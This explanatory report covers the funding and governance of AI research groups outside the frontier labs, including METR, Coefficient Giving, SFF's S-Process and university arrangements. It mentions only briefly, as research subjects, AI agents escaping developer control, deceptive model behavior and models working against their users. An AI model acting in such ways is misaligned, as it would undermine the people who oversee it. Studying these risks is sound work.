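# How AI research organizations outside the frontier labs are funded and governed

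## What kinds of organizations do AI research outside the frontier labs?

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Charities, university centers, online volunteer groups and a few small companies also do a good deal of AI research. Some of these outside groups build and publish their own models, while others study how models work, what harm they could do or which rules should govern them. Outside groups called evaluators test a company's models or review its safety claims, and they do much of the public checking of the labs.

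Most AI research groups outside the frontier labs sell little or nothing. They depend on gifts, grants, university budgets and free services, and some of those services come from the companies they study. A group's legal form determines who makes its final decisions, but not which supporters it needs to keep operating.

### Who is in charge

Ai2 is an independent research organization in Seattle with its own board. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and Ai2's *About us* describes it as a nonprofit. METR, also a nonprofit, tests what AI agents can do by themselves and whether their developers could lose control of them. Like many AI safety groups, it relies on donations. The Future of Humanity Institute was a center inside Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a collective of volunteers on a chat server. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that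 looks for deceptive behavior in models, left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Ai2 and METR differ in funding and research subject but share a legal form, so the five kinds of organization do not each have a distinct legal form.

| Legal form | Example | Who can dismiss the director | Who owns the results | Who can close it |
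|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity with its own board | Ai2, METR | The board | The charity | The board |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Apollo Research until January 2026 | Usually the sponsor | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor |
| University center | Future of Humanity Institute | The university | Authors and university, depending on the work | The university |
| Unincorporated group | EleutherAI at its start | No one formally | Each contributor | No one formally; it ends when people leave |
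| PBC | Apollo Research now | The board, which shareholders elect | The company | The board and shareholders |

A US charity of this kind gets its status from section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts. It has no shareholders, and its board has the final say. *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, explains that under California law a board may delegate authority but remains responsible for what the charity does and fails to do. The California Attorney General (2024) likewise tells directors that they may hand daily operations to staff but must keep ultimate authority over all activities. A board can therefore dismiss a founder. In many charities the sitting directors also choose their successors, and a donor who supplies most of the budget has no vote, so the donor's power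 comes from being able to stop funding the charity.

A charity normally owns the code, data and reports that its employees produce on the job, and its board cannot simply give them to private owners. Apollo Research had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to take into the new company, then paid the nonprofit that price. If a board closes a charity, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to charitable purposes.

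Young groups often put off founding their own charity and work under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations on their behalf. In the most common arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and holds the bank account. The sponsor can therefore dismiss the project's leader, even though that leader may make every research decision.

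University centers are in a similar position, with a much larger host. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, granted $5,555,550 for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) lists the university as the recipient.

The University of California's rules for its formal research units show how a university can control such units. Under the Regents' *Policy on Organized Research Units* (1993), the chancellor, who heads the campus, appoints the director of a unit that serves one campus. The director is normally a tenured professor, and the unit has no faculty positions of its own. A director who loses the post can therefore return to a professorship in a department, but research staff who depend on outside grants cannot. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU)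 Review Process*, a faculty committee recommends whether to keep the director and whether to keep the unit. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures*, the chancellor approves any closure, and after fifteen years a unit must make a new case for its existence based on scholarly merit and "campus priorities". No one above the campus reviews the decision, according to the University of California's *Organized Research Units*.

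Ownership at a university depends on the kind of work. The University of California's *Copyright ownership* (2021) lets academics keep the copyright in papers, books and software from their own independent research. The university owns the copyright in what they make in direct performance of a sponsor's agreement, unless that agreement provides otherwise. It also owns the copyright in what they make with significant university resources, meaning support beyond the usual salary, office, library and computer access. The University of California's *Policy on Inventions, Patents, and Innovation Transfer* (2024) gives it ownership of inventions too, including those that researchers make with grants it receives. For an AI center, this probably means that a professor owns the paper, while the university owns a dataset or model that the grant agreement named as a deliverable.

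Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded, without any dispute over ownership. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute blames "administrative headwinds". Oxford's statement to the blog Daily Nous, which a commenter quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the decision difficult and praised the institute's work but gave no reason, so the public explanation comes only from the institute. Still, the freeze shows that a host university can stop an institute from raising money and hiring, even when donors and recruits are willing.

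A volunteer collective that has never incorporated has no host organization and, in many places, no legal existence apart from its members, so it has trouble opening a bank account or signing a contract. Contributors own what they write and usually share it under an open license. In practice, the people who control the chat server and the code repository are in charge. Members who fall out with them can copy the openly licensed work and continue elsewhere.

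Shareholders own a PBC and can expect a share of any profit, or of the price if someone buys the company. They elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The board has a legal duty to weigh a public purpose, but few people can enforce it. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, whereas a state attorney general can take a charity's board to court for misusing the charity's assets.

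### The public support test

American tax law does contain one rule about dependence on a few donors. Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation, and the second kind draws its money mainly from one source or a few, as the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains. Universities and hospitals are public charities because of what they do. A research nonprofit usually has to show that its money comes from a wide enough public. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), from the US tax authority, give the calculation:

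1. Add up the charity's support over the current tax year and the four before it. Gifts, grants and investment income go in. Fees for work that furthers the charity's mission stay out, as do "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts from disinterested donors that would endanger the charity's status.
2. Take 2% of the total. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to that amount. Spouses, certain other relatives and businesses under a donor's control count as the same donor.
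3. Count money from government bodies and from other publicly supported charities in full.
4. Divide public support by total support. A charity that reaches one third passes for that year and the next.
5. A charity below one third but at 10% or more can still pass if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported.

For example, a charity might receive $10m of support over five years, with $7m from one private foundation and $3m from sources that count in full. The cap is 2% of the total, so only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts. That brings public support to $3.2m, or 32%. The charity needs $3.33m, so it fails the main test by about $133,000 and can qualify only through the fallback.

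The remaining $6.8m of the foundation's money counts in the total but not as public support, so the charity could have passed by accepting about $430,000 less from the foundation. It could also have passed by raising about $195,000 more from sources that count in full.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.170A–9* (2014) requires a charity using the fallback to seek new public or government support continuously. Officials also weigh several factors, not all of which a charity must satisfy. The closer its percentage of public or government support is to a third, the less other evidence it needs. It helps to have a board of public officials, community leaders or experts in the field, or a record of scholarly studies that universities or the public widely use. An AI research charity at 32% with an expert board and widely read papers would have a good case, while one at 11% whose board consists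 of its main donor's relatives would have a poor one.

A new charity's status doesn't depend on the calculation for its first five years. After that, a charity that fails both tests two years in a row becomes a private foundation. It stays tax-exempt but can no longer tell donors that it is a public charity (Public Counsel, *Public Support Test*, 2025). It also owes tax on its investment income, and other foundations have to supervise their grants to it more closely, which makes it less convenient to fund.

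There is a second public support test for charities that earn fees. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, more than a third of a charity's support must come from public gifts, mission-related fees or both, and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business. But fees from any one customer count toward the required third only up to 1% of the year's support, or $5,000 if that is more. A sizable charity whose only support was testing fees from five AI companies would fail the test because it could count only about 5% of that support.

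The test is a weak measure of independence because the result depends so much on the route the money takes. If the $7m in the example had come from a publicly supported charity that pools donations, all of it would count and the result would be 100%, even if one rich person had supplied most of the pool. (The cap would apply again if that person had earmarked the gift for the final recipient.) Pooled funds are common in AI safety; METR names those of Longview Philanthropy among its supporters. A passing score is therefore weak evidence about donor concentration, the degree to which a group's money comes from a few sources.

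The IRS tells charities calculating their public support not to report donated services, or the donated use of equipment and facilities, as contributions unless a government body provides them. Under that rule, a company's free computing time or free model use would not count, so a charity could rely on one AI company for most of its experiments without any change in its public support percentage.

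### Four supplies and the withdrawal test

Every outside group needs money, compute (the processing power for training or running AI models), access to models, and staff. Model access ranges from products any customer can buy to models a company uses only internally. One way to measure a group's dependence on a supplier is to ask what would stop if that supplier withdrew. The answer depends on how long the group could last on its reserves and whether anyone else could replace what the supplier provided.

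METR is a good test of this because it publishes a lot about itself. Contributions made up 99.7% of its $13.6m revenue in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2m that year and ended it with $5.4m in net assets, enough to keep spending at the same rate for about eight months if every donor had left. Its position has since improved. In August 2026 it reported about $71m in new funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR lists more than a dozen donors and funds without giving amounts, so an outsider cannot tell from the list whether losing any one of them would hurt.

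METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use significant amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models. For the risk assessment in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. If the four companies withdrew, METR could pay for tokens and keep testing public models, but its work on internal models would stop because it could not get them elsewhere.

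METR has acknowledged the problem. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said that its work as an auditor would depend partly on the companies' willingness to give access. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR is "definitely not immune" to conflicting incentives and gave free model access as an example.

A group that mainly tests other people's models gets compute along with access, because the company that owns the model runs it on its own machines. A group that trains models has to get compute separately. If such a group relied on donated chips and lost them, training would stop, though its researchers could still study models they had already finished training.

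The labs compete with outside organizations for staff more than they supply it. METR needs people who understand current safety research. Barnes wrote that this means hiring people who might otherwise work at a lab, and that recruitment is "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising". In *Careers*, METR promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. Pay made up about half of METR's spending in 2024. If donations fell, METR would therefore soon lose researchers, and it could also lose them if lab salaries rose, even if no donor left.

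### What capture means

A supplier has leverage over an organization that depends on it, but may never use that leverage. Capture is a lasting shift in what an organization asks, finds or leaves unsaid, toward the interests of a party it depends on, whether or not anyone intends it. A conflict of interest is only a tie, financial or personal, that gives someone a reason to reach one conclusion over another. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states that a conflict "does not imply wrongdoing on anyone's part". A reader can often find a conflict in a list of donors, but establishing capture requires evidence that the organization's work changed.

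Capture, unlike bribery, doesn't require anyone to agree to deliver a particular result for payment. Suppose an evaluator relies on a lab for early access to new models, and its staff notice that invitations come more slowly after a harsh report. Without any request from the lab, they soften the next report, and a year later they drop a line of testing that the lab finds tiresome. By then they may sincerely think the testing was never very useful.

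Shared beliefs between a funder and its grantees can look like capture from outside. A foundation whose staff fear that AI could cause human extinction will tend to fund researchers who fear it too. If those researchers held the view before they received the money, and would hold it without the money, the grant has not captured them. It may still alter the field, because funding only like-minded researchers expands work on some questions while work on others stays small, even if no organization changes its views. Detecting this effect requires looking at who received money and who did not, since evidence about one group cannot show it.

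An evaluator may report that a lab's safeguards work simply because they do. Agreement with a supplier points to capture only if the group would have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence without the tie. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usual approach is to compare the same group's work before and after the tie began, or the work of groups with and without the tie on the same question. Findings that hurt a supplier's interests count against capture, though a group can report small faults while keeping quiet about large ones. Silence is the hardest to check, since a study that no one began leaves nothing to compare. Any evidence of it is mostly in contract terms on publication, abandoned proposals and former employees' accounts.

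## Who funds independent AI nonprofits, and who decides?

Coefficient Giving spends more on AI safety than all the other specialist funders combined. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. About a dozen smaller funders supply the rest, and some of them draw on the same donors. Nonprofits that study the present harms of AI, or the power of the companies that sell it, rely mostly on a separate set of large American foundations.

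### The funders and their shares

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list of AI safety funders, including itself. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it picks grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Staff search, with some open calls |
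| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Staff; no way to apply for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Staff advise wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Staff search |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Staff search, with an occasional open call |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Outside recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Outside reviewers |
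| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15m | $40m | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Open calls, mostly for academics |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Short applications, quick decisions |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10m | Rolling applications |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Regrantors and individual donors |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Applications to fund staff |
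| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. SFF began as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give away his money. AISTOF fills urgent gaps on behalf of several donors. Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

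Coefficient's share of AI safety funding falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all funders' shares, so a single funder would score 1 and ten equal funders would score 0.1. AI safety funding scores about 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to just under two equal funders in 2025 and about three in 2026.

These numbers are rough because the table mixes published grants, announced plans and Manifund's own guesses. Longview's $200m, for instance, was a target on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250m is also an estimate, because the foundation has published no list of its AI grants. Without that row, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62% and the score 0.42, so more than two fifths of the apparent decline in concentration depends on one unconfirmed figure. For Coefficient,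 Manifund added up two public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a narrower count, which includes only technical safety, security and the training of new people. On that count, Coefficient committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone.

Some money is probably counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6m over three years to BlueDot, a training organization that now makes small grants, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a funding call worth around $10m that Astralis and Macroscopic run together, and either or both funders may have counted it.

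The table also makes funding look more dispersed than it is, because it lists funds rather than donors. Moskovitz supplied $29.03m of the $63.13m that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and both backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, with $10m from Tallinn and about $5m from Moskovitz, according to the launch post. Grouping the 2026 figures by donor, and counting all of Coefficient's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's, raises the couple's share to 56% and the score to 0.35. That slightly overstates their share, since Coefficient also directs other people's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200m of the more than $1bn it directed across all causes in 2025.

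The score barely changes because Coefficient's figure was already so large. The overlap matters more to a nonprofit that has fallen out with Coefficient and needs another funder. If such a nonprofit had turned to SFF in 2026, 46% of the money there would also have been Moskovitz's. Manifund gives no breakdown by donor for Longview or AISTOF, so outsiders can't complete the calculation.

Small donors provide very little of this funding. Longview is closing a fund that anyone could give to. In 2025, 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5m, an average of about $690 each.

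### Grantmakers who go looking

Coefficient's grantmakers usually find projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. One person investigates a possible grant, and typically only one colleague then has to actively approve it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, asked for help with an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10m twelve days after the first conversation.

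Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams at Coefficient, so a large share of these grantmakers probably work there.

Coefficient does sometimes invite applications. In 2025, while still called Open Philanthropy, it opened a large call for technical safety research, with a guide that set out 21 research directions and about a hundred example projects. The call helped raise its technical safety giving from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, across more than 200 grants. An open call gives a chance to people the funder might not find through personal networks. But the funder still chooses the questions, and applicants have a reason to describe their work in its terms.

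Coefficient is also putting more effort into creating grantees. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which publishes a list of initiatives it would like to exist and offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200m. In the CEO letter, Alexander Berger warned against fitting grantees into a funder's own vision "almost like subcontractors", and praised funders who defer to what grantees know. He also asked staff to take ownership of whole problems, recruiting founders where necessary. Berger acknowledged the tension and left each team to find its own balance. A founder recruited by Coefficient for a project on its list may well believe in the project, but would find it awkward to announce a year later that it was a mistake.

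### How SFF combines several judges

SFF leaves the valuations to part-time outsiders, whom it calls recommenders. Twelve served in 2025, in three tracks. Six sat on the Main Track, and three each on two smaller tracks that Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes as aimed at freedom and fairness. The procedure, known as the S-Process (for "simulation"), runs roughly as follows, going by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and accounts of other rounds:

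1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a fast award from one of about 40 people who each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Winning one guarantees a place in the next round.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
3. The recommenders argue about their estimates and revise them.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, setting how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
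5. Software divides the budget among the recommenders on that basis. It then simulates each of them spending a share in small steps, always on whatever that person values most at that moment.
6. The funder makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Suppose a funder gives two recommenders $100,000 each to divide between a theory group and a policy group. The first recommender values the first dollar to the theory group at 10 points and the first dollar to the policy group at 4, with both values falling steadily to zero once a group has $200,000. The second sees no value in funding the theory group and values the first dollar to the policy group at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $120,000. The first recommender's whole share goes to the theory group, because even the last dollar there is worth 5 points, more than the first dollar to the policy group. The second recommender's whole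 share goes to the policy group. Each group gets $100,000, although one of the two recommenders would have given the theory group nothing.

If the funder trusts the first recommender more, it might give that recommender $150,000 to allocate and the second $50,000. Once the theory group has $140,000 and the policy group has $50,000, the first recommender values another dollar to either group at 3 points, and so divides the remaining $10,000 between them. The theory group ends with about $143,000 and the policy group with about $57,000.

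A group therefore needs the support of one enthusiastic recommender rather than a majority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in 2025. Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $1,561,000 of this and Main Track recommenders for $46,000. MIRI's chief executive and its president were both on the Main Track that year. In an earlier round, recommenders could not fund groups with which they had a conflict of interest, and a similar rule in 2025 would produce this kind of split.

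SFF tempers this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated extra judge that uses the average of everyone's curves. It directed $3.58m of the $34.33m in 2025. The funder still keeps much of the control, because it picks the human judges and decides how much money each of them directs.

### Regranting and small grants

Regranting delegates decisions further. A donor gives someone a budget, and that person decides alone which grants to make. On Manifund, regrantors publish their grants and can complete a grant in days. Manifund moved $7.05m to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. SFF's Speculation Grants work similarly.

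Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026 and has now decided its first round, combines regranting with something like the S-Process. Donors can read applications and reviews before committing money, and they can follow reviewers they trust. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving that round. Donors pay a 5% fee, of which 2% goes to the reviewers, based on how much money donors let each one direct. Reviewers therefore earn more when donors trust them, whether because they judge well or because they recommend what donors already like. Some invited grantmakers can also approve grants immediately and recover the money from the next round.

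The arrangement partly replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which for years was a main source of small grants to individuals and new groups. Through 2024, the fund gave away about $5m to $6m a year in 100 to 200 grants, but in 2025 it gave only $1.2m in 20 grants. EA Funds, the charity program that ran it, closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Of the remaining $3.7m, about $2.8m was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9m went to start the Transformative AI Fund.

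BlueDot now makes the most small grants, with about 1,250 in the first ten months of 2026. It takes five days on average to decide on awards of up to $20,000. In September it took over Coefficient's program for people moving into AI safety careers, with support from a Coefficient grant. A researcher who once applied to the Long-Term Future Fund may now get an answer much faster, but the money is more likely to come originally from Coefficient.

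### SFF's disputed 2026 round

SFF's 2026 main round was its largest and its first with more than one funder. SFF recommended 115 grants worth $63.13m, compared with an estimate of $14m to $28m. The Freedom Track directed $31.22m, though SFF had expected it to direct $2m to $4m.

The round's organizers also publicly acknowledged that it had gone badly. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, wrote on 9 September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators [recommenders], delays in grant decisions". Ashkie added that SFC had not facilitated some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The rule about violence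 is easy to defend and fairly easy to apply. The rule about public debate could cover a good deal of sharp criticism, depending on who interprets it, and it lets SFC, as administrator, block a grant that the recommenders support.

SFC consulted a new panel of nine outside organizations about grants whose merits were in dispute, asking them to respond positively, negatively or not at all to 30 to 35 proposals. SFC says the panel only gives advice, and that earlier messages wrongly presented it as able to approve or veto grants. Four members are public: the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF had recommended funding for three of the four in 2025, including $919,000 for FAR.AI. Such members know the field well, but they are also giving private opinions on groups that compete with them for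 the same money. Because the other five members have not been named, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether any of them is a competitor.

On 3 October, three days after publishing its recommendations, SFF withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. It had recommended $258,000 for his work the year before. SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and gave no scientific reason for the decision. Wentworth had already received an earlier Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Donors may choose not to support someone whose statements they find repellent, but the episode was a reminder to other grantees that a funder can withdraw a recommended grant before paying it, for reasons other than the research.

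### Three large awards

The biggest recent grants place different conditions on their recipients. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, started in June 2026. It announced $160m from Coefficient the following month. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient committed $108m as a base and made the other $52m conditional on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient is the only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

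Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their users, has grown over several years with support from the same funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy first recommended four grants totaling $9.42m, then another $10.7m over 18 months, or about $7m a year. All of this was general support, which the recipient may spend on any part of its mission. In 2026, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70m over two years, or at least $35m a year.

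FAR.AI lists more donors. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported raising over $30m in commitments during 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body. FAR.AI says this variety helps it stay independent and survive changes in funding. It may be right, but the announcement gives no amounts per funder. SFF's recommendation that year came to about 3% of the total. If Coefficient gave most of the rest, FAR.AI would be nearly as exposed as a group with one funder.

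If Coefficient withdrew, Resolution would have to stop once its reserves ran out, while FAR.AI would have other funders to approach. Redwood would struggle to replace $35m a year, which would have taken everything SFF gave away in 2025.

General support gives a group freedom while it lasts. Staff can drop a failing project or start an unfashionable one without asking the funder, whereas a restricted grant would tie them to a named project or purpose. SFF's 2025 recommendations were also for general support, even when the money went to a project inside a larger charity. But the freedom shrinks as the grant nears its end. A group on a two-year grant has to know well before the end of the second year whether it can keep its researchers, so it can comfortably risk displeasing its funder for less than the full 24 months. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will face this pressure a little later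 because Coefficient's grantmakers recommended its $68m over three years.

Grant conditions can make a group more or less dependent on its funder. The conditions Resolution described concern hiring and computing needs, not results, and Resolution says it will count evidence that alignment is hard as a proper use of the money. But they reward growth, and a larger payroll makes it harder to manage without the next renewal. SFF's matching pledges, new in 2025, tend to reduce dependence because SFF pays them only as other donors give, at a rate set in advance. This also makes them less secure than plain grants. They made up $9.7m of SFF's $34.33m that year, including $428,000 of the $548,000 it recommended for METR.

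### The foundations behind work on present harms

Manifund's table leaves out most of the money for research on how AI is affecting workers, minorities, elections and market competition. Groups in this area tend to see the power of AI companies as the main problem, and many distrust talk of extinction. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, is one example. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), which announced fellowships worth up to $25,000 each for nine journalists, accused large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

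The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017, studies the concentration of power in the technology industry and argues for tougher regulation. It refuses corporate money and relies on foundations. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) works with people affected by AI systems, such as data workers and refugees. Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. DAIR started with $3.7m from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations.

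AI Now's rule against corporate gifts means that no company can pressure it by threatening to withdraw funding. The rule also excludes the richest donors in the field and leaves the institute dependent on program officers at a fairly small number of foundations. Those foundations have broad missions and support many other causes, so an AI group can lose its grant because a new foundation president prefers climate or housing, even if no one objects to its research.

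In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500m over five years. MacArthur and Omidyar Network lead the coalition, and Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard are among the other members. The pledge averages $100m a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, and research groups will receive only part of it because it also has to cover education, culture and work. Coordination could spare small groups ten separate applications, but it could also make the other members less willing to fund a group that one member dislikes.

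The two pools overlap in a few places. In 2025, SFF's Fairness Track recommenders directed $170,000 to a responsible AI lab at Cornell. They directed $1.8m overall that year, about 5% of SFF's total, and $8.02m, or 13%, in 2026. For most groups, however, moving from one pool to the other would mean persuading people with a different view of the main danger.

### Should so few people decide?

Supporters of concentrated funding argue that good grants in this field are hard to recognize, and that full-time grantmakers get better at it. Coefficient's favorite example is MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to the student side project that grew into MATS, and the first group had five fellows. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Thousands of small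 donors would probably never have heard of the original project. But Coefficient chose this example itself, and a fair test would also count the early grants that failed.

Speed is another advantage. A funder that can commit $160m in six weeks may get a research group working a year earlier than a committee of cautious foundations would, which matters a lot if AI keeps advancing at its present pace. A director with one generous donor also spends less time writing grant applications.

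Critics worry about what happens when the main funder is wrong, slow or suddenly gone. The FTX Future Fund, briefly one of the field's largest funders, stopped in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and some grantees lost money they had counted on. A slow funder does less visible damage. In the letter, Berger concedes that Coefficient's technical safety team had a "slow start" before 2025, and says that by early that year the shortage was of funding and talent, no longer of useful research ideas. If so, some researchers had probably been waiting for money that the largest funder had but was not yet giving out. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main constraint. A group can therefore go without a grant because nobody had time to consider it, and other donors may see the lack of a grant as a bad sign.

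The two sides are arguing partly about different things, because funding decisions can be made by experts without all the money coming from one source. Several expert funders could compete, and a group that one misjudged could apply to another. That works only if the funders have separate money and separate judges. Lightcone Commons adds new donors, but its fifteen reviewers include Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were SFF recommenders in 2025. The manager of AISTOF also advises the safety program at Schmidt Sciences.

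How much this matters depends on a group's size. A researcher who needs $100,000 can try BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and SFF, and at some of them needs to convince only one person. An organization that spends $35m a year would need more than half of SFF's 2026 budget, or more than a third of what Macroscopic or Astralis plans to give to everyone. Coefficient has encouraged its strongest grantees to grow to that size, and the more they grow, the fewer funders could replace Coefficient.

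## Who pays for AI research at universities?

A tenured professor's salary doesn't depend on any one donor, but it is a small part of what an AI research group costs. The professor or the center has to raise most of the money for doctoral students, engineers and computing time from governments, foundations, rich individuals and companies. The mix varies a lot. Stanford's main AI institute is funded largely by gifts, Montreal's is funded by government grants and industry contracts, and Berkeley's best-known AI safety center grew with money from one foundation.

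### How money reaches a research group

| Source | Who signs | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Government grant | The agency and the university | Research on a topic the agency has announced |
| Endowment | The donor and the university, once | A named chair or center with a lasting purpose |
| Corporate affiliate program | The company and the university, usually every year | Meetings with professors, contact with students, sometimes a say in projects |
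| Unrestricted gift to a professor's group | The donor and the university or its foundation | Goodwill, with no promised results |
| Student fellowship | The company or foundation and the university | An early relationship with a possible recruit |
| Dual appointment | The professor and both employers | Part of the professor's working time |

A professor writes the proposal for a government grant, but the university's contracts office negotiates the terms. The university also adds a charge for buildings and administration, known as overhead. Each large American university negotiates its overhead rate with the federal government. At a rate of 55%, which is in the usual range, an agency pays $1.55m for $1m of research. The calculation usually excludes tuition and large equipment. Many foundations refuse to pay more than 10% or 15% for overhead, and universities generally take a smaller percentage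 of gifts.

In May 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, tried to cap overhead on new university grants at 15%. The cap would have cut the university's share in this example from $550,000 to $150,000. A federal court struck it down in June.

Gifts involve much less paperwork. In a brochure, UC Berkeley (2013) advised companies that an unrestricted research gift is often the best way to meet their needs. The company gets no rights to the results. For the professor, such a gift works much like general support for a nonprofit, including the worry that it may not be renewed.

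Companies pay published prices to join university affiliate programs. In 2019, 68 Stanford departments took part in such programs, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019). Membership in Stanford's Center for AI Safety starts at $50,000 a year and includes invitations to talks and an annual summit, as well as display of the company's logo, according to the center's *Industry Affiliates Program*. Members at a higher level can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000. The center publishes its software openly and shares member-funded research with all members and the public.

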